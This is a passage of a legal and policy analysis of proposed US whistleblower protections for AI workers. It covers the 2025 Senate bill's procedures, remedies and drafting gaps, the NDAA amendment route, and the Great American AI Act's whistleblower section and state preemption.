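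Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) counted eight appeals courts that use the broader definition. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog, so the definition still varies by region. Murray cited Ninth Circuit decisions for the broader definition, and that court covers California, so a researcher in San Francisco might have a slightly easier case than one in New York.

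### A dismissal with two explanations

Sayidali and colleagues cite a January 2026 dispute in which OpenAI dismissed a safety executive shortly after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

The 2025 bill was not in force, but the case shows how its test would work. She would first have to show that she had reported a breach of federal law or a substantial and specific danger, because an objection to a product is not automatically a protected disclosure. If she could show that, the short interval between her objections and her dismissal would probably be enough to start an investigation.

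Winning would take more evidence. Investigators would want to know when the accusation of discrimination first arose, whether whoever decided to dismiss her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others accused of similar conduct. Most of this evidence would have to come from the company's files or its current employees. It may also be hard to establish who made the decision. Murray's jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant only the person with the final decision or also colleagues who had contributed informally, for instance by not fighting for him.

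She should win if OpenAI invented or exaggerated the accusation to get rid of a critic, and lose if the accusation was true and her objections played no part. The two-stage test matters most if both explanations are partly right. If she did discriminate, but OpenAI would have only warned an executive who had not raised objections, then her objections contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would lose because it could not show that it would have fired her anyway.

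Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation. That fairly describes what outsiders know, but the bill would give her an investigation and, later, a chance to demand documents in court, and it would not require her to disprove everything the company says. Fisher Phillips advises employers that a thorough human resources process, showing that a decision was fair and consistent, is among the best defenses. Records of that process would help an honest employer, but a dishonest one could create them to justify a decision it had already made.

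### Moving the claim to court

The right to move a complaint from the Labor Department to federal court is called a kick-out. AIR21 does not provide one, so an airline worker must stay in the department's procedure until the final appeal. Under the 2025 bill, the fired researcher could sue after 28 September 2027, 180 days after she filed, unless the company showed that she had caused the delay in bad faith.

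The department could meet every deadline in AIR21 and still take longer than that. It has 60 days to investigate, the parties have 30 days to object, and the department has 120 days after a hearing to issue its final order. These periods total 210 days, not counting the hearing itself. A worker whose case is still in dispute will therefore usually be able to sue.

In court, either side may have a jury decide the case. The researcher could also expect fuller access to the company's documents than in an administrative hearing, where the administrative law judge has broad power to limit such requests to save time. But lawsuits are expensive and can be very slow. UBS fired Murray in early 2012, and he still had no final judgment in his favor when the Supreme Court turned down his second petition in November 2025. His lawyer told Claims Journal that they had first tried the case eight years earlier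 (*Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025).

The move to court could also make the researcher's case harder to prove, because of what looks like a drafting mistake. The Senate text applies AIR21's burdens of proof to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor" but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not expressly apply them in court. A company could argue that a jury should apply only the words "because of" in the bill's ban on retaliation. Courts often read those words to require the worker to show that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report.

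A court should probably reject this argument, since it would make a worker's case harder simply because the department was slow. But the researcher would have to choose between the two routes without knowing how a court would rule. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that applies the same burdens in court.

### Three years or six

The bill bars a lawsuit brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the facts behind her claim. It also bars any lawsuit after ten years. Read literally, either of the first two limits is enough to bar the suit, so the earlier one applies. Gitau and colleagues instead interpret them as "whichever is later," a phrase that is not in the bill.

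The difference can be several years, as the table shows. All periods run from the date of the retaliation.

| When the worker learns the facts | Last date to sue if the earlier limit governs | Last date to sue if the later limit governs |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 3 years | 6 years |
| 4 years later | 6 years | 7 years |
| 8 years later | 6 years, so already too late | 10 years |

The ten-year limit supports Gitau and colleagues' reading. If no one could sue after six years, a separate ban on suing after ten would have no effect, and courts try not to read a law so that part of it is useless. Dodd-Frank does not resolve the question, because its retaliation provision joins the same periods with the same "or," but the wording fits Dodd-Frank better because that law lets a whistleblower sue without first going to the Labor Department.

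The fired researcher knew the facts immediately, so she should treat 3 March 2030 as her deadline to sue. The deadline could matter if she spent years in the department's procedure, waiting for a judge or the review board, before deciding to leave for federal court. The longer limits would help someone who learned later that her old employer had secretly blacklisted her. That person would still have to complain to the Labor Department first, probably within 90 days of finding out. The sponsors should add "whichever is later" if that is what they mean.

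### What the researcher could recover

The bill gives a worker who wins her case her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including lawyers' and expert witnesses' fees. It also allows "any other appropriate remedy," which could include pay instead of reinstatement if returning would be unworkable.

Suppose a court reinstates the researcher in September 2028, after 18 months without work. That would be quick for a contested lawsuit. She would have lost $450,000 in salary and $600,000 in equity, or $1.05 million in all. Her award would depend heavily on whether equity counts as back pay.

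| How the court treats her equity | Award before interest and other damages |
|---|---|
| It awards nothing for equity and doubles only her salary | $900,000 |
| It doubles her salary and awards the equity once, as damages | $1.5 million |
| It counts equity as back pay and doubles both | $2.1 million |

If equity did not count at all, "double" back pay would give her $150,000 less than she had lost. Pay like hers is not unusual in the industry. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity.

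Gitau and colleagues think the current text probably lets a worker recover vested shares and include unvested ones in back pay or damages. But they warn that courts have called such losses speculative, citing *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, which held that stock options are not wages. The researcher could answer that AIR21 requires an employer to restore a worker's "compensation" and the other terms of her job, and those cover more than wages. To settle the question, Gitau and colleagues would define back pay to include "equity or equity-like compensation."

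An employer could object that doubling equity would produce windfalls. If the company's shares tripled in value while the researcher was out of work, her $600,000 in lost equity would be worth $1.8 million, and doubling it would give her $3.6 million for the shares alone. The proposal does not specify when a court should value the shares, and a private company has no daily market price to use.

Congress could avoid this problem by ordering the company to give her the shares that would have vested, or their current value, and doubling only the salary. This would put her where she would have been if the company had kept her, whether the share price rose or fell. Gitau and colleagues also want a larger award as a deterrent, and point out that $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. But even $2.1 million would be only 0.035 percent of that sum.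 The strongest reason to cover equity is to compensate the worker, and Congress would need another measure to deter a wealthy company.

### The Labor Department's record

The 60-day investigation in the researcher's timetable is optimistic. OSHA received 14,125 complaints in fiscal year 2025, opened cases on 3,352 of them and completed 3,245 investigations, according to its budget request for 2027. The average pending case was 151 days old, down from 187 the year before. Because these cases were unfinished, the average investigation may well take longer from start to finish. OSHA's targets for the average age of pending cases are 260 days in 2026 and 185 in 2027, both longer than the 180 days after which the bill would let a worker take the case to federal court.

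An older audit by the department's inspector general found that completed investigations took an average of 279 days in 2020, according to the worker advocacy group NELP. Whistleblower Network News' *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* reports on another audit, which covered the OSHA region that includes California, where several leading AI companies are based. In that region, 88 percent of investigations exceeded their legal time limits, by an average of 634 days. OSHA has since reduced its backlog, so these figures may overstate the current delay.

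Few complaints lead to a finding of retaliation. OSHA's statistics for 2018 to 2023 give the following outcomes for 2023. The Sarbanes-Oxley cases are probably a better guide to AI claims than the total, which is mostly workplace safety complaints.

| Outcome in 2023 | All statutes | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Finding for the worker | 23 | 2 |
| Settlement | 868 | 17 |
| Dismissal | 2,154 | 73 |
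| Move to court | 42 | 12 |
| Withdrawal | 562 | 10 |
| Total | 3,649 | 114 |

Findings for workers made up less than 1 percent of all outcomes, so a worker who wants an official ruling that her employer retaliated is unlikely to get one from OSHA investigators. Nearly a quarter of cases ended in a settlement, however, and employers have the most reason to settle strong cases. The figures do not show how many of the dismissed complaints had merit.

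The right to go to court would therefore matter a great deal to AI workers. From 2018 to 2023, about one in nine Sarbanes-Oxley cases moved from OSHA to court, compared with about one in a hundred of the 2023 total. Financial workers, like researchers at leading AI companies, often have large sums at stake, which makes it easier to find a lawyer. A data worker on a modest wage would be more likely to depend on the Labor Department.

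The department may also give these cases to a different office. A new Office of Civil Rights would take over 24 of the 25 whistleblower laws that OSHA enforces, and presumably an AI law too, leaving OSHA with complaints about workplace safety. OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2026, and its budget request would keep only 76.

*Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, notes that 38 positions would move, roughly in proportion to the cases involved. But the new office would also handle several unrelated civil rights programs. The change could speed up AI cases if the office specialized in complex claims, or slow them down if it first had to train new investigators.

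These investigators might not know much about AI, but they would have to judge whether a researcher reasonably believed a model was dangerous, perhaps from test results that experts interpret differently. If Congress wants to rely on the Labor Department, it should fund investigators for these cases and let them consult technical staff elsewhere in government.

### A presumption of retaliation and faster relief

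To help workers prove causation, Gitau and colleagues propose a presumption, modeled on California's SB 497, that any adverse action within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The presumption would add little at the start of a case, since the Labor Department's rules already treat close timing as enough to begin an investigation. It would help more at a hearing or trial, where the worker has to prove her claim.

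Federal employees already have a similar rule. As the Second Circuit observed in Murray's case, they can show that a report was a contributing factor by proving that the official knew of it and acted within a reasonable time. The proposed presumption does not require proof of knowledge, so a worker who had written to Congress could benefit from it after a mass layoff even if nobody at the company knew about her letter.

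Employers could also object that a worker who expected to be fired for poor work might make a report to protect herself. This objection has some force because the bill covers even minor breaches of federal law connected with AI. AIR21 does little to discourage false claims, since it caps what an employer can recover for a frivolous one at $1,000 in legal fees. But the worker would still need a reasonable belief in what she reported, and the employer could rebut the presumption with records of poor performance from before her report. Congress should adopt the presumption but require proof that the employer knew or suspected she had made a report.

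The presumption would have covered a dismissal within weeks of a protected report. In the OpenAI executive's case, however, the company would have responded by citing its accusation of discrimination, and the outcome would still have depended on the same disputed evidence.

Gitau and colleagues also want a court to be able to protect a worker's job while her case continues, once there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. The bill already borrows preliminary reinstatement from AIR21, which also requires only reasonable cause, but they overlook this and describe the bill as offering relief only after a worker wins. Their proposal could still be useful. It follows a California law that lets the state's labor commissioner ask a court for a temporary order, and an order issued by a court would avoid the doubt over whether courts can enforce preliminary orders under AIR21.

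But an order that depends on the department's findings would have to wait for them. If investigators took nine months, the researcher would spend those months without pay, and a colleague on a visa might already have left the country. Letting workers ask a court for temporary relief as soon as they file would help more. Employers would reasonably want a judge to hear their side first, especially if the worker's job gave her access to model weights. The judge could address that concern by ordering the company to keep paying her without restoring her access.

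### Fines and prison terms

The 2025 bill contains no fines for retaliation. AIR21 allows the FAA to impose a civil penalty on an employer that disobeys a final order, but the FAA has no role in AI. A company that retaliated would therefore pay only what it owed the worker. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine individuals up to $10,000 for each violation and organizations up to 1 percent of their worldwide annual revenue.

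For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, nearly 24 times the researcher's largest award in the example above. A fine that large might well change how a company treats whistleblowers. But the bill applies to almost any employer that uses AI. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales and a small profit margin could face a fine of up to $200 million because one manager punished an employee for reporting unpaid overtime in its scheduling software. Employers would have good reason to oppose such fines. Congress could limit revenue-based fines to the developers of the most advanced models and set a fixed maximum for everyone else.

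The criminal penalties are harder to defend. A person who knowingly and willfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since warnings of danger are one of the main things the bill protects, the five-year maximum would apply to many reprisals against safety researchers. Individual managers would be liable as well as companies. Gitau and colleagues see this as the main advantage, because a manager may fear prison more than a fine the company pays.

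They expect the provision mainly to deter retaliation and rarely to lead to prosecutions. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that there was intent to retaliate, which is much harder than meeting the contributing-factor test. Managers might also avoid disciplining anyone who had ever raised a concern, even for serious misconduct. Fines on companies would deter retaliation with less risk of discouraging legitimate discipline, and the bill would probably lose fewer supporters over them.

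## The 2026 attempt to add the protections to the defense bill

A committee would normally correct the 2025 bill's drafting problems, but the HELP Committee had not taken up the bill by 24 June 2026. That day, Grassley and Coons instead filed AI whistleblower protections as Senate Amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. A dispute over the war with Iran then kept S. 4784 off the Senate floor, and it remains unclear whether the text the two chambers are negotiating includes the protections.

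### What the amendment would change

Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as "nearly identical" to those in the 2025 bill. They also write that the amendment strengthens the federal approach by covering contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies. The 2025 bill already does both, since its definition of a covered individual includes current and former independent contractors, and it offers reinstatement and double back pay.

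Sayidali and colleagues make this remark just after comparing the federal standard with California's SB 53, which does not protect contractors, so they may mean only that the amendment is stronger than California's law. Or the amendment may also protect a contractor's employees, such as data workers at a labeling firm, against the AI developer itself. That would improve on the 2025 bill, which probably gives such workers a claim only against their own employer. But it would also require a new definition of "employer," which is hard to reconcile with the description "nearly identical." The amendment therefore probably covers the same people as the bill.

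| Subject | 2025 bill | Amendment 6115, as Sayidali and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that break no law | Protects reports of a substantial and specific danger | Nearly identical protection |
| Mistaken reports | Protects a reasonable belief | Protects a reasonable belief |
| Who may receive a report | Supervisors, agencies and members of Congress, among others | People inside and outside the company |
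| Arbitration | Voids agreements made before a dispute | Bars agreements made before a dispute |
| Contractors | Covers independent contractors | Covers contractors; unclear whether this includes a contractor's employees |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | "Meaningful remedies"; no details |
| Canceled equity | Not mentioned expressly | Unclear whether the text covers it |

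This description leaves out several details that could decide a case: whether a worker must still show a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, whether she has more than 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, and whether the contributing-factor test applies in court. If Grassley and Coons copied the bill's wording, their proposal has the same defects.

### How an amendment gets into the final law

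Amendment 6115 is one of the 541 amendments, numbered 6020 to 6560, that the Congressional Record (2026) lists for 24 June. By July the numbering had reached 6668. Many of the amendments have little to do with defense, such as Amendment 6020, which would make a technical correction to the Safe Drinking Water Act.

Only Grassley and Coons sponsored Amendment 6115, although the 2025 bill had four other sponsors. This is weak evidence of lost support, because senators can add their names later. Still, an amendment that Tom Cotton of Arkansas filed the same day had 20 cosponsors, including Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz, both sponsors of the 2025 bill.

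Even if the defense bill reaches the Senate floor, a separate vote on an amendment is hard to get, because party leaders usually have to agree on which amendments receive one, and a single senator can block the agreement. Once the Senate votes to limit debate, its rules also require amendments to be germane, meaning closely related to the bill. An employment rule for nearly every company that uses AI would probably fail that test.

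The managers' package is a more promising route. It bundles amendments that the leaders of the Armed Services Committee consider acceptable to both parties, and the Senate adopts them together. Those leaders would normally want the HELP Committee's leaders to agree to a measure about employment. Bill Cassidy, HELP's chairman, has no general objection to using the defense bill this way. He filed at least four amendments to it on 24 June, one of them with Coons.

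The last opportunity comes when the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees negotiate a single text. They often do this without a formal conference, and they can include provisions that neither chamber has adopted. Each chamber then votes on the whole bill, so a senator who disliked the whistleblower provisions would have to vote against everything else in it, including military pay, to vote against them.

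Sayidali and colleagues say the defense bill gives the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They are probably right, but the vote would most likely be on the entire bill. Congress might never debate the whistleblower provisions, so the sponsors would have to correct any drafting mistakes in private negotiations. Those negotiations could also weaken the protections, for instance by limiting them to defense contractors.

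An amendment's official status may not show whether its wording became law. The previous year, the Senate passed its own defense bill, S. 2296, but the final text reached senators as a House amendment to a different bill, S. 1071, which they were considering on 17 December, according to the Congressional Record (2025). S. 1071 became law the next day, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 2296 (119th)*, still lists the Senate's original bill as "Held at the desk." If Congress did the same this year, Amendment 6115 would stay on the table even if its wording had become law under another number.

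### One whistleblower law that passed and one AI measure that did not

Sponsors like to attach proposals to the defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. A proposal that could otherwise wait years for a committee hearing gets a realistic deadline, and it does not need enough support to pass on its own.

Congress has passed whistleblower protections through a defense bill before. Gitau and colleagues trace the protections for employees of federal contractors and grantees, now 41 U.S.C. § 4712, to section 828 of the defense act for fiscal year 2013. Congress extended them in December 2016 to people who provide personal services under contract. The law applies well outside the military, as Barry Angeline's lawsuit over federal disaster work showed.

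But section 4712 applies to organizations that receive federal money, and Congress routinely attaches conditions to that money. The AI provisions would also bind companies that have never sold anything to the government, so they fit less naturally within the Armed Services Committees' work. The sponsors can point out, however, that the 2025 bill protects reports of national security threats and of weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a model.

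The GAIN AI Act is a less encouraging precedent. It would have required makers of advanced AI chips to give American customers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. It got much further than Amendment 6115 has, because the Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the measure, and the final law did not include it.

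GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* found that nearly all the AI provisions in the House and Senate drafts survived in the final bill, which also contained a few new ones. These additions show that an AI measure can enter the bill late, which matters for Grassley and Coons.

The high survival rate is less relevant to the whistleblower protections. The provisions GovWin describes largely concern the Defense Department's own use of AI, and include groups to develop standards and several pilot programs. Amendment 6115 was evidently not in the Senate committee's draft, since its sponsors had to file it separately. Like the GAIN AI Act, it would restrict what private companies may do, but it would cost them much less than limits on chip sales, so opponents may have less reason to fight it.

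### A separate House plan for military AI

The House began work on its own provisions for people who report problems with AI. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a draft that a House Armed Services subcommittee released on 27 May as part of H.R. 8800, the House defense bill. The draft would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department, and the Secretary of Defense would designate an official to oversee it.

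An incident would include an AI system causing unintended harm, operating outside its approved limits or performing much worse than it should. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness that could create a safety risk or lead to unauthorized behavior. Members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any level could report either through a protected process.

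Suppose an engineer at a small subcontractor finds that the navigation software in a military drone sometimes fails to keep it within its set boundaries. She could use the House process without showing that the danger was substantial or that anyone had responded to it badly. She would also know where to send her report, whereas the 2025 bill names no office to receive warnings about AI.

However, her protection would be much weaker. According to Wiley, the draft provides that someone who reports in good faith will not face "adverse contract action" on the basis of "that report alone." The word "alone" could leave her unprotected if there was even a minor additional reason for the action, whereas the 2025 bill's contributing-factor test allows for mixed reasons. The provision also concerns contracts, so it might not stop her employer from firing her.

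Wiley warns that companies may hesitate to show the department unfinished models if broad reporting rules cover them. The concern is reasonable because early versions usually have many faults. But the draft includes procedures to protect proprietary information, and the department needs to learn about faults before it uses a system in the field. Narrowing the definition of an incident would address the concern better than removing the reporting process.

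The House plan and Amendment 6115 could usefully coexist, because the House plan would help the military learn about faults in its own systems and the amendment would protect whistleblowers' jobs across the private sector. The risk for Grassley and Coons is that negotiators will treat the House plan, if it is still in the bill, as enough to solve the whistleblower problem. The plan fits the Armed Services Committees' work better, but it would not help a researcher worried about a chatbot that the military does not use.

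### The defense bill stalls over Iran

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill late on 4 June, after what Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) called politically charged debates about the Iran war and other subjects. The full House passed it by only four votes on 22 July. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reported that the vote was largely along party lines and that the bill would authorize a record amount of military spending. Earlier that month, Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, described a year of public disagreements between the Pentagon and Congress.

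The Senate Armed Services Committee approved S. 4784 by 18 votes to 9. Democrats then blocked the bill in July over the Iran war. The motion to bring it to the floor won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60.

The dispute had nothing to do with whistleblowers, but it hurt Amendment 6115's chances. While the bill stayed off the floor, the Senate could not vote on the amendment separately or adopt it as part of a package. The amendment's sponsors would have to rely increasingly on the private negotiations between the two committees.

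The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published on 6 October, went to the chairmen and senior Democrats of the two Armed Services Committees, Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. Grassley and Coons would need to persuade much the same negotiators.

Parts of the bill were still in dispute in mid-November. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported on 12 November that Democrats wanted to remove a measure on developing weapons technology with Israel. That month, Senate appropriators were also working on the separate bill that funds the military. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary by its Republican members, still refers to the authorization bill as S. 4784 and cites it for a 3.6 percent military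 pay raise. The two bills move separately, so this does not mean that the Senate had passed S. 4784.

These sources don't show whether the whistleblower provisions are in the negotiated text, or whether Congress had agreed on a final text by early December. The lack of any mention is only weak evidence that negotiators left the provisions out. A few pages of employment law could easily be overlooked in a defense bill of this size, and the text may not have been final by early December, since last year's bill became law only a week before Christmas.

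The final text of the defense bill, which may have a different bill number, will show whether the protections were included. If they are missing, Congress may never explain why, because the statement that usually accompanies the final text discusses provisions that negotiators dropped from the House and Senate bills and would not need to mention an amendment that neither chamber adopted.

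## The Great American AI Act and other frontier AI frameworks

The Great American AI Act would protect AI whistleblowers as part of a much larger law on how companies build and test advanced models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft has 269 pages in four titles, which cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Section 113, on whistleblowers, fills about eight pages. In July the sponsors introduced a revised version of the frontier AI rules as the FRONTIER Act, without section 113.

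### New federal duties to report against

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed outside organization to audit them twice a year. Those with more than $50 million would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 15 days of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

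These duties matter to whistleblowers because section 113 mainly protects reports of federal violations, and few federal laws now deal with advanced models. Under the draft, a large developer would violate federal law if it broke its own published safety promises. Luskin wanted the 2025 bill to protect reports of such broken promises.

An employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face might have had an easier claim under these rules. A framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. If her company had promised to isolate its test environments but not done so properly, she could have reported the violation before the break-in. Afterward, she could have reported any failure to notify the center on time.

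The definition of an incident also includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures," which could cover every prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. An employee could therefore easily find incidents that her company had not reported.

The draft would also give an employee somewhere to send some warnings, which the 2025 bill does not. The center would have to set up a confidential channel for incident reports from developers and members of the public. It would have to review developers' reports but only "may review" the public's, and an employee writing on her own behalf would presumably count as a member of the public. Because the channel is for reporting incidents, it may not suit someone who wants to prevent one.

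### How section 113 differs from the 2025 bill

The sponsors copied most of section 113 from the 2025 bill, including the missing comma in "policy form." The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | 2025 bill | Section 113 | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same | None |
| Employers | Anyone who "pays any compensation" for the person's work | Anyone who "pays compensation" for it | Probably none |
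| Violations of federal law | Those that relate to AI or occur during its development or use | Those "related to the development, deployment, or operation" of AI | A violation that merely coincides with the use of AI no longer counts |
| Dangers that break no law | A "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific" danger | Not mentioned, except perhaps through a reference to the law for federal employees | Depends on how courts read the reference |
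| Weak security | Any "AI security vulnerability" | Omitted | The lapse must break a federal law |
| Ordinary products containing AI | Excludes a "common commercial product" | No exclusion | Clearer coverage of products such as cars |
| Recipients | Supervisors, certain colleagues, agencies and Congress | The same | None |
| Procedure | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days | The same | None |
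| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | The same | None |
| Waivers | Rights may not be "waived or altered" | The same | None |

The omission of weak security leaves a gap in the protection. Under section 113, an engineer who wanted to report a lapse like the one William Saunders described at OpenAI would have to identify a federal law that it broke. The framework requirement might be such a law, because a large developer must describe how it secures its unreleased weights and then do what it described. But a company could commit to very little and still comply, unless the Commerce Department used its rulemaking power to demand more. Engineers at smaller developers could not rely on the requirement, because it applies only to large ones.

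Two other changes are improvements. Section 113 requires a connection between the violation and AI. An employee could still report scheduling software that cheats staff of overtime pay, but probably not a manager who filed a false tax form with a cover letter written by a chatbot. The other change drops the exclusion for common commercial products. This would help a worker who found that driver-assistance software broke a federal safety rule, because she would not have to argue about whether people buy cars for their AI.

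Section 113's narrower subject matter also fits better with the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which covers only reports of suspected violations. A worker who reports a federal violation under section 113 would normally qualify for that immunity, but a worker who uses the 2025 bill to report a danger that breaks no law might not.

The sponsors also copied the 2025 bill's procedural defects, including the short deadline for complaints, the unclear burden of proof in court and the ambiguous time limits on lawsuits.

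The definition of an employer would cause more problems here than in the 2025 bill, because twice-yearly audits would give many more outsiders access to developers' secrets. If an auditor found that a developer had hidden test results and the developer demanded her removal, she could bring a claim against her own firm for firing her, but probably not against the developer. If her firm agreed with her and saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Attorney General within seven days, but that duty would not help her if the firm chose to side with its client.

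### An unclear reference to the law for federal employees

Section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct under paragraphs (8) and (9)" of 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b). Those paragraphs contain the main whistleblower protections for federal employees. Paragraph 8 protects, among other things, reports of any violation of law or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Paragraph 9 protects people who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and some who help colleagues assert their rights.

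If the reference gives private workers the same protection, section 113 is in some ways stronger than the 2025 bill. It would protect a worker who warned about a danger, whether or not the company had responded to it. It would also protect workers who reported violations of state law or refused to obey an unlawful order. It would not cover a danger that threatened only national security, because paragraph 8 does not list that kind of danger.

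But this reading would extend the section far beyond AI, because the phrase requires no connection with AI and section 113 applies to nearly every employer. For example, an accountant at a shoe factory who told a state agency about illegally dumped chemicals could claim double back pay under an AI law. A court would hesitate to read a cross-reference as creating a general whistleblower law.

An employer would argue that the two paragraphs protect only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a private researcher cannot make a disclosure "under" them. But section 113 is aimed at private employers, so this reading would give the phrase almost no effect. A court might compromise and protect reports of danger only if they concern AI. The sponsors probably intended that limit, but they did not include it in the text.

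Sayidali and colleagues call the danger standard the defining feature of the 2025 bill, and cite a Lawfare article, *Congress Should Do Something*, that argues for fixing the House draft. This suggests they do not expect the draft to provide the same protection. A researcher deciding whether to speak should not rely on the draft either. The sponsors could remove the doubt by replacing the reference with a plain statement that the section protects refusals to break the law and reports of a substantial and specific danger from AI.

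### Three years without state rules on model development

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate what happens once a model is in use. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

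The ban would take effect immediately, but several of the federal duties would start later. Developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and the center would have 180 days to set up its channel for incident reports. If the draft became law on 1 March 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its own framework requirement that day, while the federal requirement might not apply until March 2028. The federal rules on frameworks, audits and incidents would then expire with the ban in March 2030, after about two years in full operation.

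Section 113 has no end date, so workers would keep their protection after March 2030. They would have less to report, however, because a company that abandoned its framework would no longer be breaking federal law. State laws that had not been repealed could apply again, but section 113 would protect workers who reported violations of those laws only if courts read the reference to the federal employees' law broadly.

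### Whether state whistleblower clauses would survive

The draft does not mention state whistleblower laws. Whether one survives depends on whether it "specifically" regulates the development of a model.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. This clause should survive preemption because it regulates how a company treats its workers, not how it develops models. SB 53's requirement that large developers set up an anonymous internal reporting channel should survive for the same reason.

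A company could reply that the clause applies only to frontier developers, is part of a statute about building models safely, and protects people who evaluate those models before release. That argument is weaker, but a fired engineer might spend months defeating it before a court considered whether the company had retaliated.

Even if the clause survived, it would protect less than it does now. Part of it covers reports that a company has broken SB 53, and the draft would stop California from enforcing at least some of SB 53's duties. Employees would have little reason to report violations of duties the state could not enforce. The protection for reports of catastrophic danger would keep its full effect.

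General whistleblower statutes are much safer from preemption because section 121 expressly preserves laws of general application. California's general statute protects employees who report a breach of any law, which would include the new federal duties. The general statutes in New York and Illinois also protect people who warn of danger, so workers there depend less on laws written for AI. Any ban on retaliation in New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, both frontier AI laws, would have to pass the same test as the ban in California's frontier AI law.

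A Californian safety engineer who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law has the most to lose. SB 53 protects her now, but she could be left with neither state nor federal protection if one court held that section 121 displaced SB 53's clause and another read the reference in section 113 narrowly. She is unlikely to lose on both questions, but the sponsors could remove the risk by adding one sentence that preserves state whistleblower laws. Contractors and workers in states with weak laws would benefit most, since many of them would have a claim for the first time.

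### The case for one national rule

The draft's supporters want developers to answer to a single set of rules. Section 121 includes a finding that model development requires "uniform Federal oversight." In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must unify the rules and preempt state law. He cites other digital technologies, for which he thinks a patchwork of state rules proved costly, confusing and self-defeating.

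This argument is reasonable for rules that can conflict. Two states could require different tests of the same model or set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. A company would then have to satisfy both or follow the stricter rule everywhere, which would be harder for a small company than a large one.

The argument is much weaker for whistleblower laws. A company can comply with fifty state bans on retaliation by not retaliating. Federal and state protections have also coexisted for decades, and Sarbanes-Oxley expressly preserves workers' rights under state law. A national rule would help workers most if it set a minimum that states could exceed.

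Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labor unions and consumer advocates among the draft's critics. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The concern for whistleblowers is that Congress would suspend existing state duties in exchange for federal ones that start later and soon expire.

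States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident reports and audit findings and sue developers over violations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* warns that the federal government could freeze such a lawsuit by filing its own. The draft would allow this only if the two cases concerned the same violations.

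Like the 2025 bill, section 113 does not expressly limit protected reports to those made to federal agencies. Because the act would let state attorneys general sue, a company would find it hard to argue that the section excludes reports to them.

### The sponsors leave the whistleblower section out

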